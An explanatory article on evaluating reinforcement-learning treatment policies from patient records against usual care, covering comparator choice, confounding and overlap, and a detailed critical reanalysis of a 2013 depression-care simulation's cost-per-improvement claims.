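# Evaluating AI treatment policies against usual care with patient records and cost-per-outcome measures

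## What does it mean for an AI policy to beat usual care?

Electronic health records (EHRs) contain the measurements, orders, treatments, outcomes and often bills from patients' care. From enough of these records, a computer can learn a rule for choosing treatments. Researchers then want to know whether patients would do better under that rule than under their current care. Trying an unproven rule on patients is hard to justify, so researchers usually look for a first answer in the records too. The value of such a comparison depends on how they defined the learned rule and usual care, even when the result looks decisive. A 2013 study of depression care, for example, reported a cost of $189 per unit of improvement for an AI system and $497 for usual care.

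A policy is a rule that assigns a treatment, or a probability for each treatment, to every situation a patient may be in. The candidate policy is the learned rule under evaluation. The clinicians who produced the records were also following a policy in a loose sense, though nobody wrote it down. This is called the clinician policy or behaviour policy. Usual care is the care patients receive without the AI, and it often differs from the clinician policy.

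### One patient, two decisions

Much of the work concerns sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ dysfunction. Intensive-care doctors must repeatedly decide how much intravenous fluid to give and whether to add a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem using the records of 19,275 patients, with each stay divided into four-hour blocks.

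In that format, one patient's record might show low blood pressure at noon. That reading, with her age, laboratory results and other measurements, makes up the state. Her doctor gives a moderate volume of fluid and no vasopressor. This is the action, one of 25, because Gottesman and colleagues sort each of the two treatments into five dose levels, including zero. By four o'clock her blood pressure has barely changed. The new state reflects both her illness and the noon treatment, and the doctor now adds a small dose of vasopressor. The reward is a number that scores the result. It stays at zero until the last block, when it is positive if the patient survives and negative if she dies. This patient survives, so her final reward is positive.

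Most studies treat such a sequence as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argue that this assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because the state can include a summary of the patient's history. Someone still has to choose what the summary includes, such as the last vasopressor dose or the total since admission, and the right choice depends on the clinical problem.

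The value of a policy π is the average total reward patients would obtain if doctors followed it:

V(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first decision, r_T the reward at the last, and E the average over patients treated under π. Readers need to know how outcomes are scored to interpret a policy's value. If survival scores +100 and death −100, a policy under which 79% of patients survive has a value of 58. Many studies also discount later rewards. Gottesman and colleagues put the value of the same survival rate at about 30, using a discount factor of 0.95 per block and the average stay in their data, 13 blocks.

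### Predicting an outcome and choosing a treatment

A prediction model might use the noon readings to estimate this patient's risk of death at 30%. That estimate is based on how similar patients fared under the care they received, so it doesn't show whether an earlier vasopressor would have lowered the risk. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases* reports that most available models for these diseases are of this kind and warns against using them to select treatments.

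Confusing outcome prediction with treatment choice can harm patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) considers what happens when clinicians withhold an effective treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, perhaps because ventilators are scarce. Those patients then do badly, as predicted. The model still separates good outcomes from bad ones after deployment, so a hospital that checks only its accuracy would count it a success. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object to the wider criticism of prediction models that people draw from such cases, arguing that estimating a person's risk is a legitimate aim in itself. That seems right, but predictive accuracy alone cannot show that one policy beats another, because that claim is about what would happen if treatment changed.

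Comparing an AI policy with usual care is difficult because a patient's record contains only the outcome of the treatment that patient received, such as fluid at noon and a small vasopressor dose at four. Two decisions with 25 options each allow 625 treatment sequences, and the outcomes of the other 624 are unknown. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with only three yes-or-no decisions, on ventilation, sedation and vasopressors, where all but one of the branches end in unobserved responses. More measurements of the same patient would not fill the gap. An analyst has to use outcomes from other patients who received the other treatments and assume that those patients were comparable.

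### The exact comparison

The quantity that a study tries to estimate, its estimand, is a difference between two values:

V(candidate) − V(usual care)

The claim that an AI policy beats usual care has a definite meaning only for a specified population, starting point, time horizon and outcome. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026), a stroke study, specifies all four. The population is 44,894 patients with acute ischaemic stroke (a blocked artery in the brain) from a registry of 20 South Korean hospitals. Follow-up starts in the acute phase, and the policy covers two decisions about clot-preventing drugs, one in that phase and one at discharge. The outcome is disability at three months on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

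Rhee's standard final reward is minus the Rankin score divided by six, with 0.3 subtracted for death and 0.1 added for a score of 0 or 1. Moving a patient from 3 to 2 is therefore worth about 0.17, which helps readers judge whether a reported difference is large. Rhee also ran the comparison using disability at one year, in the 35,744 patients who had that follow-up. This is a different estimand because both the time horizon and the population have changed, so the two results may differ even if every calculation is correct.

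### Four meanings of usual care

The simplest measure of usual care is the average outcome in the records. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy*, a 2023 sepsis study, tested whether the lower confidence bound on the learned policy's reward exceeded the average reward of the treatment patients received. Using the average requires no model of how clinicians choose treatments, and it includes the effect of anything they noticed at the bedside but didn't record.

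A comparator can also be a model fitted to the clinicians' choices. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a reassessment of learned treatment policies, trained a neural network to reproduce doctors' sepsis dosing and scored it alongside the candidate policies. Such a model may miss part of what guided the doctors. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Learn Optimal Regimen Plan for Alzheimer's Disease* (2023), the researchers took patterns from the data, ran one round of policy evaluation and improvement, and called the result the clinicians' policy, assuming it was very close to the real one. But an improvement step shifts choices towards treatments with higher estimated value, so the result may not resemble any clinician's practice.

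The comparator can also be a stylised rule, such as "always treat", or a written protocol or guideline. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one of each in a simulation of metastatic prostate cancer. The rule is continuous treatment with the drug abiraterone, which represents the standard of care. The protocol, taken from a small pilot trial, pauses the drug once a blood marker falls below half its starting level and resumes it when the marker returns to the starting level. Over 65 months, virtual patients averaged 50.35 months without progression under the learned policy, 29.58 under the protocol and 15.81 under continuous treatment. The learned policy's advantage is therefore 20.8 months over the protocol and 34.5 months over continuous treatment.

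These results are averages, and a policy that does better on average can still do worse for many patients. The protocol beat continuous treatment by nearly 14 months on average, but 28.4% of the virtual patients progressed more than three months sooner under it.

In the prostate example the learned policy comes out ahead either way, but that won't always happen. Suppose a clinic has 100 patients with depression, 60 mild cases and 40 severe, and one drug. Mild cases improve by 6 points on a symptom scale without the drug and by 5 with it, because of side effects. Severe cases improve by 2 points without it and by 8 with it. The clinicians prescribe the drug to 10 of the mild patients and 30 of the severe ones. The candidate policy would give it to all the severe patients and half the mild ones. The guideline reserves it for severe cases.

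| Comparator | Average improvement | Candidate (6.5) minus comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded average outcome | 6.1 | +0.4 |
| Fitted model that ignores severity (40% chance of the drug for everyone) | 5.1 | +1.4 |
| Always give the drug | 6.2 | +0.3 |
| Guideline, followed exactly | 6.8 | −0.3 |

With the same patients and drug effects, the candidate policy beats three versions of usual care and loses to the fourth. Its largest win is against a poor imitation of the clinicians. Its lead also depends on the mix of patients. In a clinic with 20 mild and 80 severe patients, its lead over the recorded average grows from 0.4 points to 1.1, even though the candidate is unchanged and doctors prescribe at the same rates within each group.

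### Usual care varies and moves

*Defining usual care comparators when designing pragmatic trials of complex health interventions* (Turner, Huntley and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 methodological articles and found that usual care for one condition can differ between patients, practitioners, sites, countries and periods. Some trial researchers accept the whole range, which they call unrestricted usual care. Others write a protocol for the control group, which makes the result easier to interpret but may make the comparison less like everyday practice. Either way, they seldom describe usual care well. *Selection and reporting of usual care comparators when designing primary care trials* (Dawson, Turner and colleagues, 2025) examined 83 primary-care trial protocols and found that 60 gave only a basic description of usual care and one acknowledged that it varied between sites.

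Usual care can vary widely even within one health system. The planners of an Italian diabetes trial surveyed the participating public clinics and found "extreme heterogeneity" in usual care (*A randomized trial to evaluate a complex, co-created, culture-sensitive intervention*, 2025). Researchers also cannot infer current practice from guidelines. *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies*, a 2024 consensus statement, notes that actual practice may differ widely from recommendations and can change quickly, as it did when clinics adopted telehealth during the Covid-19 pandemic.

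When usual care is measured from patient records, the recorded average blends many clinicians' policies. A candidate policy can score above the average of 20 hospitals and still do worse than the best of them. Usual care also changes over time. To avoid comparing the candidate with a mixture of old and new practice, Rhee kept only patients admitted after 2018, when new national guidelines standardised clot-preventing treatment. Future changes are harder to deal with. Gottesman and colleagues warn in their 2019 guidelines that a learned policy may stop working in the same hospital a year later if treatment standards shift.

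### Why simple baselines belong in every comparison

In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) asks researchers to report simple clinical baselines alongside the learned policy. Examples include treating everyone, treating no one and copying the clinicians' most common choice, all of which take little effort to add. In the invented clinic, the most common choice is no drug for mild patients and the drug for severe ones. Copying it requires no learning about outcomes, yet it would score 6.8 and beat the candidate.

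Something similar happens with real records. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) describes a policy for rheumatoid arthritis that always picks the treatment clinicians most often chose for patients in the same state. The reward was 10 minus a disease-activity score, so higher values are better. The policy's estimated value was 0.7, compared with −1.1 for recorded practice and between −1.8 and 0.0 for four policies from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that optimises sequences of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (2024) includes a coarser baseline of this type, a "one-size-fits-all" policy that applies the most frequent setting to every patient, as well as a policy that picks settings at random.

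*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) includes random treatment as a lower bound on performance. That is a reasonable expectation for a policy's true value, but the estimated value of random treatment can be higher than that of clinicians' actual practice. In one of the sepsis comparisons by Luo and colleagues, random dosing scored an estimated −3.84 and the clinicians scored −4.39, where higher is better. Matsson and colleagues obtained 97.9 for random sepsis treatment on a scale that ends at 100, against 71.6 for actual practice. Their estimate for random treatment had an effective sample size of 1.6, so it was about as precise as an average over one or two patients, out of 2,297. It is far more likely that the evaluation failed than that intensive-care doctors do worse than chance, and a learned policy's high score from the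 same method should be treated with the same suspicion.

Testing a policy of treating no one reveals other faults in an evaluation. Gottesman and colleagues found that, with one common estimator, never treating sepsis appeared to outperform every other policy, including the doctors'. The estimator kept only patients who received neither fluids nor vasopressors, and those patients were less ill to begin with. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) notes that other sepsis researchers had also seen high scores for a "zero-drug" policy, using the same methods they used to justify learned policies.

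A comparison can also mislead because of how it defines the outcome. Xie and colleagues tried a definition of cancer progression that counts tumour growth only while the patient is on treatment. Under that definition, withholding the drug whenever the rules allowed gave 53.79 months without progression, the same as a policy trained to extend that time, because growth during treatment breaks didn't count. For their main comparison, they counted growth past a fixed threshold whether or not the patient was taking the drug.

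## How did one study reach $189 for AI and $497 for usual care?

Both figures come from simulated patients. Bennett and Hauser (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence Framework for Simulating Clinical Decision-Making*, used clinic records to model how patients' scores change during treatment for depression, then ran several treatment policies on the model. Each point of improvement cost $189 under their AI policy and $497 under their stand-in for usual care, a rule that gives every patient the maximum of eight sessions.

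### The patients and the decision

The records came from Centerstone, a mental healthcare provider that saw more than 75,000 people a year at over 130 outpatient sites in Tennessee and Indiana. Most of the 5,807 patients in the sample had major depression, and about 65% also had a chronic physical condition such as hypertension or diabetes. Bennett and Hauser drew 500 patients at random for each simulation and estimated the model's probabilities from a separate sample.

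The researchers measured improvement with the Outcome Rating Scale, on which patients rate how they are doing personally, in close relationships, socially and overall. Each rating is worth up to 10 points, so the total runs from 0 to 40, and higher is better. At Centerstone, patients answered by moving a slider on a screen at the start of a session, according to *Data Mining Session-Based Patient Reported Outcomes (PROs) in a Mental Health Setting* (Bennett, Doub and colleagues, 2011), which describes the six-month pilot that introduced the scale there. *Spanish Versions of the Outcome Rating Scale and the Session Rating Scale* (Andrade-González, Rodrigo-Holgado and colleagues, 2021) cites the scale's original validation study, in which patients averaged 19.6 points before treatment and people without a mental disorder averaged 28.0. One point is about an eighth of the gap between those two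 groups.

The only choice in the simulation was whether to continue or stop treatment. The AI did not choose between medication and therapy, between kinds of therapy, or between weekly and monthly visits. Bennett and Hauser describe their framework more broadly, as the basis for an AI that can "think like a doctor". The pilot data would not have supported a comparison of treatments, because nearly every patient received outpatient therapy.

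### How the AI decides when to stop

The AI policy treats the problem as a Markov decision process. The state is the change in a patient's score, which Bennett and Hauser sorted into five bins:

- a fall of more than 4 points
- a fall of between 1 and 4 points
- a change of no more than 1 point either way
- a rise of between 1 and 4 points
- a rise of more than 4 points

They used the records to estimate how likely each change was at the next session, with three transition models that differ in how much of the patient's history they use. Take a patient who had gained 8 points by her previous session and then lost 2 at the latest one. The simplest model ignores her history and gives her the same chances as any other patient. The local model uses only the recent loss of 2 points, and the global model uses her net gain of 6. There was some reason to expect history to help, because in the pilot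 a patient's change by the third visit was the strongest predictor of later improvement.

At each session, the program builds a search tree of everything that could happen up to the eighth session. The tree alternates between the two choices and the five possible changes in score, and in the worst case it contains more than 100,000 states. The program then works backwards from the ends of the tree. Wherever the patient's score could change in several ways, it averages the results according to their probabilities. Wherever there is a choice, it keeps the option with the lower expected cost per point. If J(t) is the lowest expected cost per point at session t, then

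J(t) = min { cost per point if treatment stops now, p₁J₁(t+1) + … + p₅J₅(t+1) }

Here p₁ to p₅ are the probabilities of the five changes, and J₁ to J₅ are the lowest expected costs per point after each of them. The program plans again when the next score arrives, or from an estimate of the patient's state if the score is missing. Bennett and Hauser's cost measure, cost per unit change (CPUC), is the cost of treatment divided by the change in score, with a special rule for patients who gain less than a point.

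In an invented example of such a decision, a patient has gained 5 points in three sessions at $250 each, so stopping now gives a cost of $150 per point. A fourth session would bring the total cost to $1,000, with an even chance of adding 3 points or none. The cost per point would then be either $125 or $200, an average of $162.50. Because the program calculates one session ahead, it stops treatment, even though another session would add 1.5 points on average.

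### The policies and their results

Bennett and Hauser compared this policy with two fixed rules, which they chose to represent two ways of paying for care. Under the rule that produced the $497 figure, treatment always continues up to the eighth session. This rule represents fee-for-service, or payment for each service. Under the other rule, treatment stops after three sessions regardless of the patient's progress. This represents a case rate, or a fixed payment per patient.

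They also tested a simpler rule, called Max Improve, which looks at the patient's history but doesn't plan ahead. It acts as if the most likely change at the next session were certain. They tried nearly 100 combinations of decision rules, transition models and settings. The main results with some scores missing, as in real clinics, are below. The last three policies use the global transition model.

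| Policy | Cost per point | Average improvement (standard deviation) | Average sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after three sessions | $305.53 | 2.56 (8.07) | 3.00 |
| Always treat | $497.00 | 4.73 (8.45) | 8.00 |
| Max Improve | $251.83 | 6.07 (6.90) | 4.76 |
| MDP | $189.93 | 5.59 (6.44) | 4.11 |
| MDP with extra weight on outcomes | $223.74 | 6.24 (6.63) | 4.68 |

The MDP has the lowest cost per point, $189.93, which appears in the abstract as $189. Max Improve produced more improvement, 6.07 points against 5.59, but used about two-thirds of a session more per patient. The MDP produces more improvement than Max Improve only when outcomes are given extra weight, and then by 0.17 points. Most of the advantage over always treating therefore seems to come from checking a patient's progress before continuing, which doesn't require a search tree.

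The finding that patients improved more with half as many sessions depends on the assumption that patients' scores stay the same, on average, after they stop treatment.

### Is $497 really usual care?

In the abstract, Bennett and Hauser call the $497 "treatment-as-usual", but it comes from a stylised rule applied to simulated patients. For Centerstone's actual patients, they calculated averages of about $540 per point, 4.4 points of improvement (standard deviation 9.5) and 7.1 sessions. They argue that the rough match with the always-treat results gives their simulation "some ground validity".

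The match suggests that the model produces a realistic average improvement for patients who stay in treatment about as long as Centerstone's patients usually did. This is a weak test because Bennett and Hauser estimated the model from the same provider's records. A large mismatch would have exposed an error, but a model can reproduce the overall average and still be wrong about particular groups of patients. The AI's advantage comes from patients whose treatment it would stop after about four sessions, and an average over people who typically had seven is little help in checking the model's predictions for them.

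The always-treat results come from the transition model that ignores history, while the $189 comes from the global one. Comparing the always-treat results with the recorded averages therefore tests a different model from the one behind the AI's result. Bennett and Hauser don't make clear which model generated the simulated patients' scores. If the scores for the two policies came from different models, that could explain part of the AI's lead.

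Centerstone's clinicians did not follow an always-treat rule either. Patients averaged 7.1 sessions, so some finished before the eighth, whether by their own decision or their clinicians'. The rule also doesn't closely match how Centerstone was paid. Bennett and Hauser describe it as a fee-for-service provider, but Bennett and colleagues reported that it received both fee-for-service and case-rate payments at the time of the pilot.

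A comparison with the recorded averages would have favored the AI more than the one Bennett and Hauser chose. The MDP's cost per point would have been 65% lower instead of 62%, and its improvement 27% higher instead of 18%. But simulated patients would have been compared with real ones, so any error in the simulation would have counted as an effect of the policy.

### Checking the headline claims

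Bennett and Hauser write in the abstract that the AI achieved $189 per point of improvement, against $497 for usual care, and that it could "at the same time" improve patient outcomes by 30–35%. These results come from different settings of the AI, so a clinic could not have both. The $189 setting produced 5.59 points of improvement, 18% more than the 4.73 points from always treating. A 30% gain would require at least 6.15 points, which the MDP reached only when Bennett and Hauser gave outcomes extra weight. Those settings produced between 6.17 and 6.35 points at $220 to $249 per point, which is still no more than about half the cost per point of always treating.

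Bennett and Hauser also claim that adjusting the AI gives "approximately 50% more improvement" for roughly half the costs. They base this on the setting with 6.24 points at $224, but 6.24 is 32% more than always treating achieves and 42% more than the recorded average. A 50% gain over always treating would require 7.1 points, and no policy in their tables averages more than 6.41.

The "half" is roughly right for cost per point, which falls by 55%. If every session costs the same, going from 8 sessions to 4.68 cuts total cost by only 41%. Getting 50% more improvement for half the total cost would cut the cost per point to a third of the original, or about $166, which is lower than any figure in the tables.

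A third version appears on Hauser's laboratory website, where Coroian and Hauser's *Intelligent clinical decision support with Markov decision processes* describes a potential improvement of over 50% in cost and over 40% in outcomes. It doesn't name the comparator, but the figures are consistent with a comparison of the $224 setting with the recorded averages, which gives a 59% lower cost per point and a 42% higher improvement. The same simulation can therefore yield a gain of 18%, 32% or 42%, depending on the setting and the comparator.

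### How certain is the improvement?

Bennett and Hauser report standard deviations but no confidence intervals, so the intervals here are a separate calculation from their figures. The difference between the MDP and always treating is 5.59 − 4.73 = 0.86 points. If each result comes from 500 independent patients, the standard error of the difference is

√(6.44²/500 + 8.45²/500) ≈ 0.475

and the 95% interval is 0.86 ± 1.96 × 0.475, or about −0.07 to 1.79 points. The data are compatible with no gain at all, and also with a gain twice as large as the one reported. If the same 500 patients went through both simulations, the interval could be narrower, but Bennett and Hauser don't give the information needed to calculate it.

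For the $224 setting, the same method gives a gain of 1.51 points with an interval of about 0.57 to 2.45, which excludes zero. But Bennett and Hauser singled out that setting after seeing the results of many, and the best of many noisy results tends to overstate the true gain.

The fall in sessions is far more certain. Patients averaged 3.89 fewer sessions under the MDP than under always treating, a reduction of 49%. Bennett and Hauser give no standard deviation for the number of sessions, but it can't be larger than about 4, because every value lies between 0 and 8. Even at that maximum, the 95% interval would run from about 3.5 to 4.2 fewer sessions.

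Most of the difference between $497 and $189 also comes from the shorter treatment. Cutting sessions from 8 to 4.11, with improvement unchanged, would lower the cost per point to about $255. Adding the 18% gain in improvement would lower it to about $216. The remaining difference presumably reflects how CPUC combines individual patients' results.

All these intervals cover only the random variation from simulating 500 patients, not the uncertainty in the transition probabilities, which came from a limited number of real patients. Bennett and Hauser could easily have narrowed the intervals by running the simulation more times, but that would not have made the model of treatment more accurate.

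### How much change counts?

Scores on a short questionnaire vary from week to week even when a patient's condition is stable. Researchers therefore use a reliable change index, the smallest change in one person's score that measurement error alone is unlikely to produce. In the pilot, Bennett and colleagues counted a change of more than 4 points as reliable, and the same threshold defines the two outer bins in the simulation. Of 714 patients, 52.8% improved by this standard and 19.6% got worse.

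Other researchers have used higher thresholds. *The effectiveness of goal setting and monitoring in school‐based humanistic counselling*, a pilot trial with young people, used 6 points. Andrade-González and colleagues calculated 9.15 points for 60 Spanish outpatients. The thresholds differ partly because the index depends on how widely scores vary in the sample and how consistent the answers are.

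The MDP's average improvement of 5.59 points passes only the lowest of these thresholds, and the 0.86-point difference between policies is far below all of them. That difference could still matter, because the thresholds apply to changes in one person. An average gain of 0.86 could mean that one patient in ten did 8.6 points better while the rest did no better.

A more useful comparison would be the share of patients who reliably improved under each policy. Bennett and Hauser don't report that share, but their averages and standard deviations allow a rough estimate if changes in score follow a bell curve.

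| Threshold for reliable change | Improved: MDP | Improved: always treat | Worsened: MDP | Worsened: always treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 60% | 53% | 7% | 15% |
| 6 points | 47% | 44% | 4% | 10% |
| 9.15 points | 29% | 30% | 1% | 5% |

These are approximations, since a rule that stops treatment at particular scores probably distorts the curve. They suggest that the AI's advantage comes more from avoiding deterioration than from producing large improvements. With the strictest threshold, always treating does as well as the MDP at producing reliable improvement. Whether the AI would prevent deterioration depends on what happens to patients after they stop treatment, and Centerstone's records contain no scores from that period.

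### Later work

The later publications did not settle that question. Bennett and Hauser's (2015) patent application, *Clinical Decision-Making Artificial Intelligence Object Oriented System and Method*, presents the same method, results and headline claims, with no new patient data. It also repeats an apparent error from the original manuscript. In both documents, the results table for a variant of the MDP is identical to the table for the standard version, although the text describes different results, so readers cannot check the claims about the variant.

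Hauser later studied stroke with Coroian, using data from the International Stroke Trial. In their simulations, an MDP policy reduced deaths from 20% to 16% and raised full recovery from 19% to 30%. A one-step-ahead policy led to 6% more deaths than the human doctors' decisions. Planning further ahead may therefore matter more in stroke than in the depression study, where Max Improve came close to the MDP, though both studies' results are simulated.

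Bennett later studied diabetes. *Artificial Intelligence for Diabetes Case Management* (2018) uses data from a large state-wide population to look for groups of patients whose physical and mental health follow similar courses. That is a different task from choosing when to stop treatment. DePaul University lists Bennett's more recent projects as robotic pets for elderly patients and sensors that track patients' health at home.

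## When can records show what another policy would have achieved?

Bennett and Hauser had to make assumptions about how patients would fare after stopping treatment. Every comparison based on records needs similar assumptions about what would have happened under other treatments. These assumptions can matter more than the amount of data, as a small invented example shows.

### A helpful drug that looks harmful

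A hospital treats 100 patients with mild disease and 100 with severe disease. Its doctors give a drug to most of the severe cases and few of the mild ones.

| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Severe | 40 of 80 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All | 58 of 100 (58%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Patients given the drug recovered more often than untreated patients with the same severity of disease, by 10 percentage points in mild disease and 20 in severe. The drug looks harmful in the overall totals, with 58% of treated patients recovering compared with 70% of untreated ones, because 80 of the 100 treated patients had severe disease, compared with only 20 of the 100 untreated ones. This is confounding by indication, the bias that arises when the reasons for choosing a treatment also affect the outcome.

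Suppose the candidate policy is to treat everyone. To estimate its value, an analyst takes the recovery rate among treated patients in each group and applies it to the whole group:

V(treat everyone) = 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%

Under usual care, 128 of the 200 patients (64%) recovered. Treating everyone would therefore raise the recovery rate by 6 percentage points, provided severity is the only confounder.

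Epidemiologists call this method standardisation. In the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), Hernán and Robins apply it to 20 invented heart patients. Of the 13 who receive a transplant, seven die, compared with three of the other seven, so death looks 26% more likely after a transplant. But the transplant patients were more often in critical condition beforehand, and after standardisation the risk of death is 50% with or without a transplant. The investigators in the example assign hearts by lottery, with better odds for critical patients, so they know that being in critical condition is the only confounder. Researchers using hospital records can't be sure that the confounders they adjust for are the only ones.

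Without any causal assumption, we can learn much less from the records about treating everyone. The 58 treated patients who recovered still count as recoveries, but any number of the 100 untreated patients, from none to all, might have recovered with the drug. The recovery rate if everyone were treated could therefore be anywhere from 29% to 79%. More patients would not narrow that range, because its width depends only on the share who went untreated. The recovery rate under usual care, 64%, falls inside the range.

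### What has to be true

Analysts rely on three assumptions to get from that range to a single figure. One is consistency, which means that a treatment leads to the same outcome however the patient came to receive it. This can fail when one label covers several treatments. In the sepsis data that Gottesman and colleagues used, the highest fluid level covers the top quarter of doses, so a policy that recommends this level could mean any of them. Zhao notes that a recorded action may also be an order rather than the treatment the patient received. A policy can also be hard to define. *Determining Targets for Antiretroviral Drug Concentrations* examines how children with HIV would fare at different blood levels of the drug efavirenz, but doctors can control those levels only through the dose and perhaps through how reliably the children take it.

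The second assumption is no unmeasured confounding at any decision. Among patients who look the same in the records, those who received different treatments must have been otherwise comparable. Suppose a doctor gives a vasopressor because a patient's skin is mottled, a sign of poor circulation that nobody enters in the record. The treated patients will be sicker than untreated patients with the same recorded readings, and the drug will look worse than it is. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical check can confirm that the data include every confounder, so researchers have to rely on clinicians' knowledge of the disease.

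Analysts can also lose a recorded confounder when they summarise the records. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients' current measurements into 100 clusters and learned a sepsis policy that used the cluster as the patient's state. When they repeated the clustering from other random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on an average of only 26% of treatment choices. Calling such a summary the state of a Markov decision process assumes that it is adequate, and Zhao warns against treating that assumption as proof that the confounding has gone.

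The third assumption, overlap, is that clinicians sometimes gave similar patients the treatment that the candidate policy recommends. The policies that Gottesman and colleagues learned tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the worst organ dysfunction. Most of those patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The algorithm had no data on similar patients who went untreated, so it ranked an option that doctors had rarely or never tried above treatments with known poor results.

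Overlap matters only for the treatments the candidate policy would choose. If the invented hospital had given the drug to every severe patient, analysts could still use its records to estimate the results of treating everyone, but not of treating no one. Analysts can check for poor overlap by counting patients, which they can't do for unmeasured confounding. Adjusting for more characteristics makes unmeasured confounding less likely but makes overlap worse, because it leaves fewer similar patients to compare. For example, 20 yes-or-no characteristics define more than a million groups.

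Even when all three assumptions hold, the records can't show how many patients a treatment helps or harms. The rise in recovery among mild patients from 80% to 90% could mean that the drug helps 10% of them and harms no one, or that it helps 20% and harms 10%. In *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making*, Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez (2021) distinguish between asking how new patients would do under a policy and asking whether a particular past patient would have survived under it. To answer the second question, researchers also have to model the unrecorded influences on that patient's outcome.

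Many researchers leave these assumptions unstated. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* (Smit, Krijthe and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 79 studies of intensive-care treatments that change over time. Only seven mentioned all three assumptions, and 54 did not mention overlap. Reinforcement learning studies left the assumptions out more often than studies using methods from epidemiology did.

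### When a measurement is both a result and a reason

Doctors in the 200-patient example decide once. When they decide repeatedly, earlier treatment can change a measurement that they use to choose the next treatment. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* gives an example from HIV care before 2016. Doctors started antiretroviral drugs once a patient's CD4 count, a measure of immune cells, fell below a threshold, and the drugs then raised the count. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* describes the same pattern in rheumatoid arthritis, where disability influences who gets methotrexate, which reduces disability.

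Time-varying confounding occurs when earlier treatment changes a patient's condition, which then influences both later treatment and the outcome. Ordinary adjustment for that condition can make the estimates worse. In an invented sepsis example, doctors make treatment decisions at noon and four o'clock. Fluid at noon raises the share of patients with normal blood pressure at four from 40% to 80%. Of the patients with normal pressure at four, 90% survive, compared with 60% of those with low pressure. Fluid therefore raises survival from 72% to 84%. But an analyst who compares only patients with the same blood pressure at four will find no benefit, because the fluid improves survival by raising blood pressure. If the analyst ignores the four o'clock reading instead, the estimated effect of a vasopressor will be confounded, because doctors use that reading to decide who gets one.

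The solution is to adjust each decision only for what doctors knew when they made it. For fluid at noon, the analyst first estimates what blood pressures would be at four if everyone received fluid, then averages survival across those pressures: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. Epidemiologists call methods that do this g-methods, which include both weighting and regression.

The choice of method can change a study's conclusion. In the review by Smit and colleagues, 17 studies reported results both with and without adjustment for confounders that earlier treatment had affected. Most estimates changed substantially, and three reversed direction.

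### Designing the comparison as a trial

Researchers can avoid some errors by first describing the randomised trial they would run if they could, then copying each part of it as closely as the records allow. This is called target trial emulation. For the depression study, the trial might look like this:

| Part of the trial | Depression example |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults starting outpatient treatment for depression who have a first score |
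| Time zero | The first session, when patients are assigned to a strategy |
| Strategies | Stop or continue as the AI recommends, or receive the clinic's usual care |
| Follow-up | Six months from the first session for everyone, including after treatment ends |
| Outcome | Change in the Outcome Rating Scale at six months, and cost of treatment |

Setting out the trial makes the missing follow-up obvious, because Centerstone's records have no six-month score for patients who stopped early.

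The TARGET guideline, set out in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial* (Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, 2025), lists 21 items for researchers to report, with the ideal trial and its emulation described side by side. The items include any decision rules for starting and stopping treatment, so an AI policy can be one of the strategies. If the comparator is usual care, researchers should say what that consists of. The guideline concentrates on confounding at the start of follow-up, so researchers studying repeated decisions need to report more than the checklist covers.

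In a randomised trial, patients meet the entry criteria, receive their assignment and start follow-up at almost the same moment, called time zero. With patient records, the analyst has to choose time zero, and a poor choice can produce an apparent benefit where none exists. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of surgery with no surgery for lung cancer. Follow-up starts at diagnosis, but patients may wait up to six months for an operation. If the analyst groups patients by whether they eventually had surgery, everyone in the surgery group must have survived this wait, which is called immortal time.

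Suppose surgery has no effect on mortality. Of 100 patients, doctors schedule 50 for surgery at three months and plan no surgery for the other 50. In each group, 10 die in the first three months and 10 die later, so mortality is 40% under both plans. An analyst using the records finds 40 patients who had surgery, 10 of whom died, and 60 who didn't, 30 of whom died. The 60 include the 10 who died before their scheduled surgery, so mortality appears to be 25% with surgery and 50% without.

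Real studies have shown errors of this size. Hansford and colleagues cite an analysis of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which a design with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56. A hazard ratio compares the rates of an event in two groups, so this result suggests that the treatment cut the rate by almost half. When the researchers copied the design of an actual trial, the ratio was 1.12 (95% interval 0.96 to 1.28), which was compatible with the trial's result.

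Evaluations of AI policies can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose an analyst sorts sepsis patients by whether every treatment decision matched the AI's recommendation. A patient who dies after two decisions has had far fewer chances for a mismatch than one who stays for 13. Early deaths are therefore overrepresented in the matching group, which biases the comparison against the AI.

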